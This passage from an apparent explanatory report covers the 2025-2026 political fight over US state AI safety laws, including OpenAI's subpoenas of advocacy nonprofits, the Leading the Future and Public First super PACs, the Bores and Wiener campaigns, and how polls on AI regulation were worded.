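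Federal pressure seems to have had more effect in Utah, where Fiefia's bill failed after the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader opposing it. The same may be true of Colorado, where the Democratic governor already had doubts. In both states the pressure helped existing opponents. It may also have discouraged legislators from introducing bills, particularly in Republican states, but such decisions leave no public record.

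## Lobbying, subpoenas and campaign money

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California Assembly, OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. The same month, technology investors started a political fund for candidates who wanted national AI rules instead of state laws. Until then, the two sides had argued mostly in committee hearings and in letters to governors.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

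A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony, and lawyers in a lawsuit can send one to people outside the case. OpenAI sent such subpoenas in its litigation with Elon Musk, a co-founder who opposed the company's restructuring. Encode, a three-person nonprofit, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received two subpoenas, one addressed to the organization and one to him personally. Calvin says a sheriff came to his home and that OpenAI demanded his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he says OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics.

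OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that Encode's support for Musk, and funding it had not "fully disclosed", raised legitimate questions. The company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI.

This explains some of the requests better than others. Encode had chosen to take part in Musk's case, so it was reasonable to ask whether Musk was paying for its work. But an email to a legislator about SB 53 has little to do with that case unless it mentions Musk, and OpenAI could have limited its requests to documents that did.

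OpenAI also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, which had led a petition asking California's attorney general to block the company's restructuring, and the Midas Project, the watchdog that later accused the company of violating SB 53. Unlike Encode, many of the recipients had filed nothing in the lawsuit. In The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann says it is "really hard" to see how Musk's possible funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the case. He adds that a small group faces large legal bills whether it complies or resists, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay those bills.

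SB 53 became law despite the subpoenas. Governor Newsom had already signed it when Calvin published his account in October. OpenAI is not known to have found evidence that Musk directed Encode's work on the bill. But Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project suggested that his subpoena had made the group impossible to insure.

### Leading the Future and Meta's committees

The investors' fund, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections but may not give money to candidates or plan its advertisements with them. Super PACs must name their donors, but nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which can also spend on politics, generally do not have to.

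The fund's first filing, Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), lists $50.3 million in receipts from 15 August to 31 December 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million on 22 August. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each on 12 September, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. The rest was bank interest.

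The group itself claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Some of the difference may be pledges, or money held by its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which runs issue campaigns and "grassroots" organizing against stricter rules. The venture firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, gave another $25 million between them on 11 February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

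OpenAI is not among the donors in the filing, so it is more accurate to say that its president funds Leading the Future than that the company does. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that the AI companies say they are independent of the political groups, but also that OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future.

Leading the Future says it aims to elect candidates of either party who favour a single national approach to AI regulation. It copied its methods from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily in 2024 on advertisements about issues voters already cared about. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that the group planned to advertise on subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if the advertisements did not mention AI.

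Meta set up its own committees for state elections, which decide who votes on state AI bills. By February 2026 it had announced $20 million for a committee in California and $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project. By 22 June, the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) had counted only $1.9 million in spending from Meta, though it may have missed some spending in state races.

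### Public First and Anthropic's money

Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the opposing network, Public First, to support candidates who want more government oversight of AI. On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation, saying the country needed "flexible regulation" that would preserve the benefits of AI (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026)). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

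The network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported in September that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic. That would be $40 million, twice what the company had announced in February. No public filing shows which figure is right.

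| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, at least $20 million |
| Money raised | $80.8 million by its super PACs (22 November 2026) | More than $80 million by its nonprofit arm (30 June 2026) |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
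| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Arm that need not name donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Both networks can hide donors, but Public First's candidate spending is harder to trace. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which draws on federal filings, shows that Public First's Democratic committee, Jobs and Democracy PAC, had raised $20.7 million by 30 September. About $15.4 million of that, almost three-quarters, came from the nonprofit Public First Action. A voter who looked up the committee would find the nonprofit's name but not its donors, even though the campaign wants AI companies to disclose more.

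### Who pays the advocacy groups

The groups that lobbied for the state bills also depend on a few wealthy donors. The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organization sponsored SB 1047, has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the foundation's money. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

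Critics see this as a way for a few rich people to make their views look like a broad movement. In October 2025, David Sacks, then AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning shaping rules to benefit itself at its competitors' expense.

The complaint about shared donors is reasonable. If one foundation pays for five groups on a bill's list of supporters, a legislator should not treat them as five independent opinions. The same applies to trade associations that share members, such as the several that include Google and Amazon. But knowing who paid for an argument does not show whether it is correct, and many donors to AI safety groups began giving before there was any bill to influence.

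The accusation of regulatory capture fits the enacted state laws poorly. The laws exempt small competitors from the heaviest duties, and the required paperwork costs Google or OpenAI very little, so Anthropic gains almost nothing when they have to do it. Anthropic might gain more from stricter rules, such as a release ban that delayed a competitor's model, or from a reputation for safety among its customers.

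### The campaign against Alex Bores

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The Leading the Future network made him its main target. By late November it had reported spending $37.3 million on 50 races, according to Citation Needed, and Bores was the only candidate it had spent money to defeat.

Some of its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose technology helps US Immigration and Customs Enforcement carry out deportations. Current and former Palantir employees called this highly deceptive, because the company was much less involved in such work when Bores was there (Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’*). The advertisements used Democrats' dislike of Palantir to try to defeat a candidate who wanted to regulate other technology companies, although one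 of Leading the Future's own backers, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir.

Most of the money on Bores's side arrived late. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), dated 10 June, lists $3.9 million in total spending for him. The committee's final total was $15 million, so it spent about $11 million in the last two weeks. Employees of AI companies also gave directly to his campaign. By 4 June, people at Anthropic had given $186,000 and people at OpenAI $57,500, according to Transformer, even though OpenAI's president was helping to fund the campaign against him.

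Bores lost on 23 June to another Democratic assemblymember, Micah Lasher, by 35.0% to 39.1%, according to the count cited in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that groups supporting Bores had spent about $19 million and Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against him. But Lasher also had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so outside support for the two candidates was nearly equal.

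Leading the Future can claim that it helped to beat a prominent author of an AI law, but the winner, Lasher, promised to pursue the same regulation. On election night he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

The victory also lost the group some support. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In October the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

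### Scott Wiener's campaign

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was leaving. AI committees were much less visible in this race. Transformer lists no direct spending by AI super PACs for or against him, but records that Public First Action gave $3.5 million to Abundant Future, a committee that supported him. Of this, $3 million became public three weeks before the election, when Zhou (2026) reported it in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*.

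It is unclear why Leading the Future stayed out. Its strategists may have thought Wiener would win anyway, or they may have wanted to avoid another expensive fight after the one over Bores.

Wiener's other donors had their own reasons to support him. The Intercept (2026) reported that he opposed a one-time state tax on billionaires and a San Francisco tax on the wealthiest businesses, which matched the priorities of two top donors to a super PAC backing him. His campaign was mainly about housing, public transport, health care and opposition to Trump. Wiener used AI as a campaign gimmick, launching a chatbot and billboards that parodied his opponent, Connie Chan, over her record on housing and transit. He withdrew them after five days, when Pelosi and other Democratic women condemned them (Head Topics' *Scott Wiener Wins San Francisco Congressional Seat From Nancy Pelosi*).

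Pelosi, who had criticized SB 1047 in 2024, endorsed Chan, but cited Chan's work on health care, education and labour. Wiener won in November, leading 55% to 44% with just over half the votes counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. In his victory statement, he mentioned AI in a list that also included high-speed rail and universal health care.

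### What the spending achieved

Leading the Future backed winners more often than Public First did, but it chose easier races. According to NDTV Profit, many of its candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI. It did badly when it took risks, spending $5.2 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina. Many candidates backed by either network would have won without its support.

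Adam Kovacevich, who heads the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wants legislators to expect an attack if they regulate AI without the industry's agreement, while Public First wants them to expect help. The signal could lead a legislator not to introduce a bill, even when a candidate loses or nobody spends anything in a race, but that effect would be almost impossible to measure.

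Politicians also do not always side with the groups that spend money to elect them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. The group may do better by supporting politicians who already agree with it. Committees that Transformer calls "pro-innovation" spent $400,130 supporting Representative Jay Obernolte, whose FRONTIER Act would override part of the state laws. A group needs fewer senators on its side to block new federal rules than to pass them.

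### What the polls measured

Polls on SB 1047 clearly showed how wording affects results. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked Californians about a bill that would require safety tests for advanced AI and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It found 59% in favour and 20% against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it in its own poll as creating a new state agency with power over how companies develop AI, and mentioned huge fines and job losses. It found 28% in favour and 46% against.

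Few respondents could have known the bill well enough to correct for the costs missing from the institute's description or the dangers missing from the Chamber's. The two polls therefore mostly show that people like safety tests and dislike fines and job losses. Neither reliably estimates how Californians would have voted after hearing both sides.

Questions in national polls are broader. The Pew Research Center found that 58% of US adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, the Los Angeles Times reported in February 2026. This is good evidence that people want more regulation, but the question was about government in general and did not cover whether states should act before Congress does. Someone who wants a strict federal law overriding every state law could give the same answer as a supporter of SB 53.

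Poll results also differ on how much voters care about AI. Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue. In the NBC exit poll that November, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*).

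Some of the increase may be real, because the Hugging Face breach and other AI-enabled attacks happened between the two surveys. But the questions also differed. A person comparing 39 issues has to rank most of them below prices or health care, while someone asked about one subject can call it a major factor without ranking it against others. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of their effect on electricity bills and local land.

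Campaign polls need even more caution. During the Manhattan primary, a Public First Action poll put Bores first with 20%, while Leading the Future's most recent poll had him at 11%, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Each group had an incentive to publish results that made its own spending look effective.

### What the elections say about catastrophic risk

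Two-thirds of voters in the exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, so writing an AI safety law is unlikely to seriously hurt a candidate. Wiener's win is consistent with that. But the poll did not distinguish between kinds of harm, which could include lost jobs, cheating in schools, chatbots that endanger children or a model that helps somebody make a virus. A voter can worry about the first three without thinking the last is at all likely.

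The two races are even weaker evidence. Lasher promised to regulate AI, so Manhattan voters could support such rules without choosing Bores, and San Franciscans had many reasons to like or dislike Wiener after his years in the state Senate. Neither result shows how many people had heard of the RAISE Act or SB 53, or would have wanted the release ban that Hochul removed. A survey could measure support for such a ban directly by describing a ban on releasing dangerous models, along with its likely drawbacks, and having people choose between it and a law that only requires disclosure.
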